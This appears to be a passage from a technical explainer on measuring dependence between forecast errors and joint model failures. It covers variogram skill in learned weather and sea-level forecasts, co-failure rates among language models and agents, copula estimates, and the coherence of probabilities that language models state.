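Rising sea levels could explain part of the contrast. The paper describes removing the average and the seasonal cycle from the data but does not mention removing the long-term rise. If the rise remained, draws from 1993 to 2018 would be too low for 2022 to 2025, and a model given the current sea level would score better than them at every station. A rise common to all the stations cancels out of the variogram score, so predicting it would add no variogram skill. But the rise would not explain why variogram skill was negative.

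### Whether the summed loss is to blame

The usual training loss for a diffusion model is a sum over outputs, so it might seem to explain the failure. Training adds random noise ε to the eight true sea levels, and the network tries to predict that noise from the noisy levels u and the other inputs x. The loss is

(ε₁ − ε̂₁(u, x))² + … + (ε₈ − ε̂₈(u, x))²,

where ε̂ᵢ is the predicted noise at station i.

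Each term in the loss concerns one station, but the prediction in it depends on the noisy levels at all eight. For example, if two stations have a correlation of 0.98, equal variance, and added noise as large as the signal, the best estimate of the first station's true level is 0.34 times its own noisy level plus 0.32 times the other's. If the stations were independent, the best estimate would be 0.5 times the first station's noisy level, with no contribution from the other station. The network must therefore learn the dependence to minimise the loss.

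The best noise predictions give the slope of the noisy data's log joint probability density. Those slopes at every noise level determine the joint distribution of the original data. The diffusion loss therefore targets the joint distribution, unlike a per-output loss, which can be minimised using only each output's marginal distribution. The model may still learn the slopes badly, but adding up the squared errors does not impose independence between outputs.

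### Is the failure built into learned models?

Howard and Barnes attribute the problem to the structure of learned forecasts and argue that more data would not solve it. Their evidence comes from Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a ring. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data and tested each one on 500 starting states, with 20 forecasts per state.

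At a lead time equivalent to 5 days, CRPS and variogram skill both increased with more training data, but CRPS skill stayed higher. At 10 days, CRPS skill kept increasing while variogram skill remained near zero. At 15 days, both were near zero. A linear regression that included correlations between its errors showed the same pattern.

The researchers then compared several kinds of forecast at 5 days by dividing variogram skill by CRPS skill. The ratio was 0.75 for the diffusion model. They also tested a dynamical model, which solves the Lorenz-96 equations from slightly different starting states. Its ratio was 1.02 when the differences between starting states were very small and 0.91 when the spread of its forecasts matched the diffusion model's. A learned model that gives one forecast for each starting state had the lowest ratios, between 0.42 and 0.58. Howard and Barnes conclude that the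 gap is a property of learned forecasts.

However, a gap between the two skills does not by itself show that the dependence is wrong. Suppose several independent variables follow bell curves. A forecaster can predict a certain share of each one's variance and knows the exact distribution of the rest. This forecaster's joint distribution is correct given the available information, yet the two skills differ:

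| Share of variance the forecaster can predict | CRPS skill | Variogram skill (p = ½) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 4% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 29% | 18% | 0.62 |
| 75% | 50% | 45% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 68% | 70% | 1.03 |

The variogram score does not depend on which of two variables is higher, so it improves little until the forecasts are fairly accurate. In this example, raising the predictable variance from 25% to 50% slightly widens the gap, from 9 to 11 percentage points. A gap that persists as training data increases is therefore weak evidence of a structural fault. A lower ratio may only mean a less accurate forecast, since two ensembles with the same spread can differ in accuracy.

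The negative skill in the sea-level forecasts is stronger evidence of a fault. A forecast that is correct given its inputs cannot on average do worse than climatology on a proper score, provided that climatology uses no information that the forecast lacks. But the Lorenz-96 comparison favours the dynamical model because it uses the same equations that generated the test data, whereas real weather and ocean models only approximate the physics. The experiment did not test a dynamical model with errors in its equations.

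Adamov and colleagues made ensembles from four AI weather models by adding random noise to the models' weights. Ten days ahead, the spread was about right at individual locations, but for three of the four models it was too large for the average over the whole area, because each altered set of weights shifted the entire forecast in one direction. Restricting the noise to the largest spatial patterns prevented this in the fourth model.

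CLARA had a similar fault with a different cause. An earlier version set a minimum on part of the predicted uncertainty that was too high for its two closely linked pressure variables, and its learned correlations did worse than a fixed set. Yi and Seo then had the network predict the difference between the two pressures, which made the same numerical minimum less restrictive, and the learned correlations did better than the fixed ones. *FaCoDiff* (2026), a diffusion model designed to represent dependence between variables, had the best variogram score on eight of nine datasets in its own tests. Those tests compared it only with other learned models, so they don't show how it would compare with a dynamical one.

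## Counting failures that coincide across models and runs

An assessor can estimate how often several models fail together from a table of results with a row for each case and a column for each model. The models don't need to output probabilities. A set's co-failure rate is the share of cases that every model in the set gets wrong.

The rate at which two models fail together is often well above the product of their separate failure rates, even when different companies trained them. Neither model's training loss need be the cause, because the models can fail together when some cases are hard for both. An ordinary loss, factorised or not, scores one model's outputs and doesn't depend on another model's errors.

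### Hard cases as a common cause

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write several versions of the same program, hoping that the versions' bugs would not coincide. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why they should expect some coincidence anyway. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on case x. If the teams work independently, two versions both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives the same formula as for two invoices from one supplier, with θ in place of the supplier's error rate:

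P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Unless every case is equally hard, the probability of failure varies across cases, and independently built versions fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates.

Suppose two companies separately build systems that read the same field on an invoice, with the usual error rates of 0.55 on odd layouts and 0.05 on normal ones. The two systems then fail together on 3.25% of invoices, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Retraining either system with a different loss would change this figure only if it changed that system's error rates on odd or normal layouts.

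If failures were independent, each new system would remove 90% of the remaining joint failures. Here a third system removes only about half, lowering the co-failure rate from 3.25% to 1.68%. This is because nearly all the joint failures of the first two systems are on odd invoices, where the third system is also wrong 55% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats both versions as draws from one population. For two systems with different weaknesses, the covariance of their failure probabilities replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose one system fails more often on odd layouts and the other on blurred scans, and that these two kinds of invoice are equally common and never overlap. The systems then fail together on 0.75% of invoices, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A second system is therefore most useful when it tends to fail on different cases from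 the first.

### Repeated runs of the same model

The formula also applies to repeated runs of one model, with θ(x) as that model's chance of failing on case x. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula's assumption that separate answers to the same case are independent. The paper used eight classifiers built from language models to judge whether an AI's response to a user was unsafe. Each classifier judged 20 prompts 100 times.

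The average correlation between two classifiers' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 within a prompt, but was as high as 0.69 across prompts. The researchers estimated the total correlation of all eight answers on each prompt and compared it with the value after shuffling each classifier's answers. One of the 20 prompts showed significant dependence at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance.

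Independence within a prompt is expected because separate calls use fresh random numbers and cannot influence one another. The correlation of 0.69 across prompts is harder to interpret. Khalaf and colleagues attribute it to shared difficulty, but the correct answer also varies from prompt to prompt, so two classifiers that never made a mistake would have a correlation of 1. The correlation therefore does not measure how often the classifiers are wrong together.

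Independence within a case still gives assessors a good way to use repeated runs. For two different models, they can multiply the models' failure shares on each case and average the products over all cases. For two runs of one model, squaring the failure share gives an estimate that is too high on average. If c of r runs failed, the right estimate is the share of pairs of runs in which both failed:

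c(c − 1) / (r(r − 1)).

With six failures in ten runs, this is 0.33, whereas the square is 0.36.

Repeated runs of one model usually share more failures than different models do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated samples from the best model in a pool with answers from six models of similar accuracy. On hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated samples and 0.42 for the different models. Combining three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three samples from the best one. The advantage depended on the models having similar accuracy. When Chen tried every combination of three models from a pool of 15, majority voting on the hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three.

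### From the table to an estimate

To estimate a co-failure rate, an assessor can proceed in five steps:

1. Define a failure and grade every model on the same cases.
2. Count the cases on which all the models fail.
3. Calculate an exact confidence interval for the rate.
4. Compare the rate with the product of the models' separate failure rates.
5. Repeat the comparison among cases of similar difficulty.

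The usual exact interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For k joint failures in n cases, its lower limit is the joint failure rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Like the 3/n limit, the interval assumes that the cases are independent of one another, but it doesn't assume that the models are.

The event in step 2 should be the one that makes the actual system fail. If people can recognise a correct answer when any model gives one, only cases where all the models fail matter. If three models vote, two wrong answers can be enough to make the system fail.

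### Two agents on 6,000 tasks

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had two language-model agents work in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored each agent's work, so no AI judge could add errors of its own. The first agent was always Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second was another copy of it, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from Google. Each combination completed 6,000 tasks.

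| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Product of the two rates | Second fails when first fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% |

With two copies of the same model, both agents failed on 2,177 tasks, or 36.3% (exact confidence interval about 35.1% to 37.5%). If their failures were independent, the rate would be 14.6%. When one of the agents used a model from another company, the joint failure rate was still more than twice the product of the two agents' individual failure rates.

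The second agent worked from the first agent's output, so it may have inherited some of the errors. To check this, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two other designs in which the agents received each task separately. In one of these designs, two copies of the same model both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. For models from different companies, the figure was about 64%. If two agents each failed 39% of the time and their failures were independent, it would be about 24%. Tasks that are hard for both agents, or weaknesses the agents share, must therefore explain much of the dependence.

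A model's failure rate also depends on which model it follows. Mistral Small failed on 37% of tasks when it followed another copy of itself, but on 5.9% when it followed the stronger model Grok 4.5. A good first answer evidently prevented many of its failures.

Replacing the second copy with a different model significantly reduced the dependence in all three designs. Using a model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further, but the experiment tested only one replacement from the same company and one from another, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. The product also pools six types of task. If some types are harder than others for every model, the co-failure rate will exceed the product even if the models' training is not similar.

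Summary measures of dependence can mislead when failure rates differ. The overlap was 74% with Ministral and 79% with Gemma, but Ministral was a weaker model and failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowered its overlap. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that changing company made shared failures more common. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a second failure after a first failure and after a first success, is less sensitive to overall failure rates and showed no significant difference between the two models. In the test with Grok 4.5, the overlap was only 29%, yet the published rates imply that the second agent failed on all 33 tasks that Grok failed. Reporting the four counts (both failed, only the first, only the second, neither) avoids this confusion.

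Missing answers can also bias the counts. In a test with a Meta model as the first agent, 1,365 of 2,000 planned tasks produced no usable response, mostly because the model returned an empty one. The model would quite possibly have failed the tasks on which it returned nothing, so leaving them out can make both the failure rates and the co-failure rate too low.

### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

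Researchers often reduce a table of results to the average correlation between pairs of models. Even a complete list of pairwise correlations does not determine how often three or more models all fail, as the three coins that always show an even number of heads illustrate.

Suppose instead that layout makes no difference, but one invoice in 37 is unreadable to every system. On all other invoices, the systems fail independently with probability 0.075. Each system still fails on 10% of invoices and each pair on 3.25%, the same as with the odd layouts. But ten systems now all fail together on 2.7% of invoices, compared with 0.025% before.

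An assessor who has only pairwise data must assume something about how larger groups fail together. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which gives each model a normally distributed hidden score on every case and counts the model as wrong if the score is below a cutoff. The assessor sets each cutoff to match the model's failure rate. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden scores that reproduces how often both fail. For two of the invoice systems it is about 0.50, whereas the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their records of right and wrong answers is 0.25.

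| Systems that all fail | Independence | Odd layouts | Unreadable invoices | Gaussian copula fitted to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 0.025% | 2.7% | 0.16% |

For ten systems, the copula's prediction is about six times too high if odd layouts cause the joint failures and about 17 times too low if unreadable invoices do. The assessor can't tell from the pairwise data which error to expect.

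More data will not help either if the copula is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two distributions for three components with the same individual and pairwise failure rates. All three components succeed 39.2% of the time in the first and 33.0% in the second. The Gaussian copula correctly describes the first. When they fitted it to samples from the second, its "95%" lower confidence limit was below the true success rate in 36% of simulations with 250 cases and in only 1% with 2,000, because the larger samples narrowed the uncertainty around an estimate that was too high.

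If the complete table is unavailable, an assessor can calculate the range of joint rates that the known data allow. In another test, four copies of one model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The individual and pairwise rates alone allow a range of 50.8% to 55.7%, and adding the rates for groups of three narrows it to 52.7% to 53.4%. After allowing for sampling error, however, the lower limit falls to 24.6% with pairs and 41.2% with groups of three. Directly counting the tasks on which all four succeeded gives a lower limit of about 50%, so it is the better method whenever all the models have worked on the same cases.

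### 67 models on the same problems

Chen counted shared failures across 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, out of 330 mathematics problems that every model had attempted. This is a co-failure rate of 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A method that selects one of the models' answers could therefore have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

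The pairwise data predicted a lower co-failure rate:

| Source of the figure | All 67 models wrong |
|---|---|
| Direct count | 5.2% |
| Gaussian copula with one average correlation, wrongly calibrated | 0.16% |
| Gaussian copula with one average correlation, correctly calibrated | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which makes extreme joint failures more likely | 2.6% |

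An earlier version of the analysis calibrated the copula with the average Pearson correlation between right and wrong answers, 0.53, instead of the required tetrachoric correlation, 0.78. This mistake made the actual rate look 32 times as high as predicted. The corrected ratio was about 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

The directly counted rate is about 2.25 times the rate predicted by the full Gaussian copula. The size of this gap is quite uncertain, because the lower end of the interval for the direct count is 3.0%, not far above the predicted 2.3%. Chen also had to adjust the 67 × 67 table of correlations because it was not a valid correlation matrix. The adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably made the predicted rate too low.

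Chen attributes the gap to problems that defeat every model at once, like the unreadable invoices. Such problems would explain why the ratio of the actual rate to the rate predicted by the copula with one average correlation grew from 1 for pairs, where the fit guarantees a match, to 2.5 for all 67 models.

Faulty grading would produce the same pattern, because an error in the answer key marks every correct answer to that problem wrong. The scores give some reason to suspect this here. The best of the 67 models solved only 83.6% of the problems, which come from MATH-500, while DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 model had solved 97.3% of the full set, or all but about 14 of the 500 problems. Models cannot all fail together more often than the best of them fails, so some of the 17 joint failures may reflect the way Chen ran or graded the test. 17 problems are few enough to check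 by hand.

Results on other tests were similar but rested on even fewer joint failures. All 67 models failed the same 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems. The interval for the joint failure rate on the programming problems is 2.6% to 17.6%.

The rate at which all models failed together depended heavily on the answer format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, the 52 models were never all wrong on the same question. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers. Every model was wrong on the same 10 questions, or 12.7%. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed independently on a four-option question, the chance of all being wrong would be about one in three million. A co-failure rate from a multiple-choice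 test is therefore a poor guide to how often models would fail together on open-ended work. The 12.7% is less certain than a rate based on exact answers, though, because the judges may share errors too.

### Comparing cases of similar difficulty

When an assessor finds more joint failures than independence predicts, the next step is to check whether the difficulty of the cases explains them. The assessor can sort the invoices by layout, which accounts for a co-failure rate of 3.25%. If both systems failed together on 5% of invoices, the remaining 1.75 percentage points would need another explanation, such as shared training data.

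Most tests have no obvious label for difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from other models' results. The study compared 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair of models, it measured a question's difficulty by the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. It fitted a curve for each model to predict its chance of failure from the difficulty, and multiplied the two predictions for each question.

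To test whether a pair's joint failures exceeded this prediction by more than chance would explain, the researchers simulated many sets of results in which the two models failed independently at the predicted rates. They also corrected for the number of tests, since 18 models form 153 pairs. Their measure gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

Many pairs of models still failed together more often than expected. The excess was strong among Meta's Llama models, but it also appeared between models from different companies, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kuai and colleagues note that the method does not identify the cause and covers only pairs.

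The difficulty estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 16 other models, and a single number cannot capture that a question may be hard for some models and easy for others. Any difficulty the estimate misses will look like a link between the two models. If all 18 models share a blind spot, however, the method will treat the affected questions as difficult, and the results will not show the shared weakness.

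Adjusting for difficulty helps an assessor decide which models make a good pair. A risk estimate should use the unadjusted co-failure rate, because two safeguards that fail together on hard cases still let harm through.

### When models give the same wrong answer

When models vote, their errors do the most damage if they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

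These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not co-failure rates. The random baseline is also too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of wrong answers to a question with three wrong options go to one of them and 15% to each of the others. Two unrelated models would then agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Kuai and colleagues allowed for this by estimating each option's popularity from the other models' mistakes, and still found pairs that agreed more often than expected.

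More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. On Helm, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, agreement was about 5 points higher with the same difference in accuracy, 7 points higher with a shared company and 8 points higher with a shared architecture. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the pattern.

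Shared mistakes also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. An assessor who uses such a judge to fill in the table will therefore miss some of the cases in which models fail together, unless people or reliable code check a sample of the answers the judge accepted.

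## Asking a language model how likely several risks are together

An assessor without failure records can ask a language model to state the joint probability of several failures. The answer may not match the joint distribution that the model's token probabilities define, because the model writes the percentage as text, usually without seeing its answers to related questions. The assessor can test the answers for accuracy and for coherence, which means that a single probability distribution could produce them all. Coherence is weak evidence of accuracy.

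### A test with four questions

Suppose two suppliers ship through the same port. Let A be the event that the first delivers late next month, and B the event that the second does. There is a 10% chance of a strike at the port. Each supplier has a 55% chance of being late during a strike and a 5% chance otherwise. These are the numbers from the invoice example, so each supplier has a 10% chance of being late, and the chance that both are late is 3.25%. Given A, the probability of B is 32.5%.

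An assessor can test a model's grasp of such a pair in six steps:

1. Define both events precisely enough that anyone can later settle whether they happened.
2. Ask for P(A), P(B), P(A and B) and P(B given A), each in a separate session.
3. Repeat each question in several wordings to see how much the answers vary.
4. Ask all four questions in one session, changing their order between runs.
5. Check whether the answers are coherent, and divide P(A and B) by P(A) × P(B).
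6. Repeat this for many pairs of events and compare the answers with the outcomes.

Separate sessions show what people get when they ask one question at a time. In a shared session, the order of the questions matters because a model that has just written P(A) and P(B) can multiply them to estimate P(A and B). The question about B given A should ask how likely B is after learning that A happened, rather than after someone caused A. For example, if someone delayed the first supplier on purpose, the delay would be no evidence of a strike.

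The answers are coherent if P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B given A) and lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B). The ratio in step 5 is 1 for a model that treats the suppliers as independent and 3.25 for one that answers correctly.

| P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(B given A) | Coherent? | Compared with the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.25% | 32.5% | Yes | All correct |
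| 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% | Yes | Joint probability too low by a factor of 3.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.25% | 10% | No | Joint probability correct, conditional too low |
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 40% | No | Joint probability impossibly high |
| 18% | 18% | 3.24% | 18% | Yes | Joint probability almost correct, but only because two errors cancel |

A model that multiplies the marginals gives coherent answers, because independence is a valid joint distribution. Those answers can still be badly wrong, as the second row shows. Coherence checks only detect inconsistencies between answers, so they can miss a failure to account for the strike.

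Only outcomes can show whether the joint probability is right. As with the invoices, about 250 unrelated pairs are usually enough to reject an answer of 1% when the true rate is 3.25%. They are also usually enough to reject an answer of 10% for P(B given A) when the true value is 32.5%. Only the 25 or so pairs in which A happened count for the second test, but the difference is large enough to detect with that few.

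### Betting against the answers

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence by treating a model's stated probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the prices are incoherent.

To find the most profitable set, the researchers used a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if that event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A stake of bᵢ on the event then earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and a negative stake is a bet against it. The program chooses stakes, with sizes adding up to at most 1, to maximise the profit in the worst outcome:

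arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of ( b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ) ].

In one example, a model gave a stock a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, a 38.33% chance of one between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance of one between −1 and 1. The first two events together make up the third, but their probabilities sum to only 78.33%. At these odds, a bettor can stake a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third against the last. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the 3.34-percentage-point difference, or about 0.0111 per unit staked.

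This profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. For them to be coherent, at least one of the three probabilities would have to change by at least 1.11 percentage points.

The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days, each being one stock on one date. For each stock-day, a model received 60 days of past returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and asked about each event in a separate session.

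The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its incoherence was not mainly random. It did depend on the wording, and some irrelevant notes, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased it substantially.

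The researchers then gave GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and asked about 16 joint events, one for each combination of the two stocks' ranges. Including these joint events raised the average profit by 0.00244 per unit staked, with a 95% interval of 0.00197 to 0.00296. This measure of profit cannot fall when events are added, so part of the increase could come from asking more questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events, and found that sets in which four joint probabilities had to add up to a marginal probability gave a profit 0.00097 higher than sets without that link.

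The joint answers were therefore not fully consistent with the separate ones. The researchers tested the joint answers only for coherence, so this doesn't show whether the model overestimated or underestimated how often the two stocks move together.

Arbitrage profit is also a poor test for rare risks. Suppose a model gives each of two risks a probability of one in a million but gives both together a probability of one in 10,000, which is impossible. The profit would be just under 0.00005, and rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit that large. For rare risks, an assessor should compare ratios of probabilities instead.

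Andrews and Sarkar describe an earlier set of consistency checks for language-model forecasters as the closest work to their own. Those checks test selected relations, whereas the linear program covers every relation among the chosen events. Two of them apply directly to a pair of risks:

- P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)
- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The linear program used on the stocks covers only unconditional events, so it does not include the second relation. A model that consistently assumes independence passes both checks.

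### Fourteen questions in one session

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about one stock's next-day return at once, its incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about each event together with its opposite also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent.

The training loss cannot have made coherent answers impossible, because the model had the same weights in both formats. Its answers were incoherent when it had to produce each number without the others in its context. In a single session, it can assign probabilities to the four ranges and add them to get the remaining probabilities.

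The training may still have contributed. If it scores each answer separately, it does not directly reward consistency between a model's answers in different sessions. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding coherent sets of answers instead. Their experiment shows only that a different format can produce coherence without any change in training.

The 14 events all concerned one stock on one day, so the model only had to add probabilities correctly to be coherent. The result therefore also doesn't show that the model understands dependence. With two stocks, the easiest way to make the answers consistent within one session is to multiply the marginals, which treats the stocks as independent. An assessor who asks all the questions in one session should therefore check the ratio in step 5 especially carefully.

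### Asking about the common cause

More questions can sometimes expose a model that has overlooked a common cause. In the supplier example, the assessor could also ask for the chance of a strike and the chance that both suppliers are late with and without one. The law of total probability combines the three answers:

P(both late) = 0.1 × 0.3025 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.0325.

If a model gives these three answers but directly estimates 1% for both suppliers, its answers are inconsistent, even though the first four were coherent. This check works only if the assessor thinks of the cause and the model can estimate the cause's effects roughly correctly.

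*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on this law, using problems in which the models had to infer hidden causes from records. In one type of problem, an inspection log left three possible causes of a fault. In another, a claim came from sources whose reliability was uncertain. Each model gave the probability of the event, of each possible cause, and of the event given each cause, with each answer given in a separate session.

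Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined one in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about the same size as a change from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to estimate the persistent gap, meaning the typical size of the gap after removing variation due to wording.

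| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap weights large gaps more heavily, so it can exceed the average gap when a model is nearly exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few, as DeepSeek V4-Pro was. The main comparison used only 90 problems, and its intervals are wide, so much of the ranking is uncertain.

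The models were nearly coherent when a synthetic problem stated every probability. They did worse when they had to turn phrases such as "most sources are careful" into numbers and judge a claim that was true only if all its parts were. On these problems, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its combined ones, while DeepSeek's tended to be higher, so the models shared no bias that an assessor could correct.

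Simpler checks missed most of this incoherence. The models nearly always gave an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to 100%. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

A large gap between the direct and combined answers was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong. Within each model, the gap's rank correlation with the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. When the two differed widely, Gemini's combined answer was usually closer to the truth, while Haiku and DeepSeek had smaller average errors with the direct answer.

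Potash kept the true probabilities of the events between 10% and 90% and treated any answer below 1% as 1%. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare joint failures.

### Combination questions in ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that has collected joint forecasts researchers can compare with outcomes. It took questions about future events from forecasting platforms and from datasets on subjects such as share prices and political unrest. Half of the 1,000 questions in each set for language models were combination questions. Each one joined two ordinary questions and asked for the probabilities of all four possible results: both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither.

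The benchmark paired questions from the same source, apparently without selecting for pairs whose outcomes were related. Two share prices often rise and fall together, but protests in Niger probably have little to do with riots in the Philippines. When two events are unrelated, a forecaster gets the best possible score by multiplying good estimates of their individual probabilities.

Even when two events are related, the Brier score would only lightly penalise a model for treating them as independent. Suppose two share prices each have a 50% chance of rising, and the two events have a correlation of 0.3. The probability that both rise is then 32.5%, but multiplying the individual probabilities gives 25%. This mistake adds only about 0.006 to the average Brier score of the four forecasts, one for each combination of outcomes.

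In the first round, the best language model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130 on combination questions. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, scored 0.076, and the public scored 0.096. But nobody had asked the human forecasters about combinations. Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts instead, and noted that this probably understated how accurate people would have been.

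GPT-4o therefore scored 0.054 worse than forecasts that assumed independence. Failing to account for dependence cannot explain this gap, because those forecasts had the same flaw. More likely reasons are less accurate probabilities for the individual events or inconsistent answers. A better test would compare each model's joint forecasts with the product of its own separate forecasts, which is possible because the models answered both kinds of question.

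Until a platform question resolves, the benchmark scores forecasts on it against the platform's crowd forecast. Platforms publish crowd forecasts for single questions but rarely for arbitrary pairs, so a provisional score for a pair usually requires an assumption about the dependence between the two outcomes.

It is unclear whether new ForecastBench rounds still include combination questions. Conference slides from ForecastBench (2025) list 500 of them in each set. A later update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describes rounds of 500 ordinary questions and mentions neither combination questions nor their removal. The older forecasts remain useful. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ForecastBench data with combination questions to study how to combine models' forecasts. Researchers could test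 dependence by selecting the question pairs most likely to share a cause and scoring those pairs separately.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Incoherent forecasts are easy to make coherent, but this may not make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

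Yuan and colleagues tried to use the reasons behind each forecast to decide which one to change. In their method, a language model first writes questions related to the original one: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader or narrower events. A forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, then answers each question separately and gives its reasons. Finally, a smaller model reads all the answers and reasons and revises each probability.

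The researchers trained the smaller model with a loss made of three roughly equal parts: the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for inconsistent forecasts, and a term that kept the revised forecasts close to the first ones. They tested the method on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations between broader and narrower events |
|---|---|---|
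| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

The trained reviser made the forecasts more accurate than any of the alternatives did, although two of the alternatives removed every violation. Most of the reviser's advantage depended on the written reasons, and without them the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

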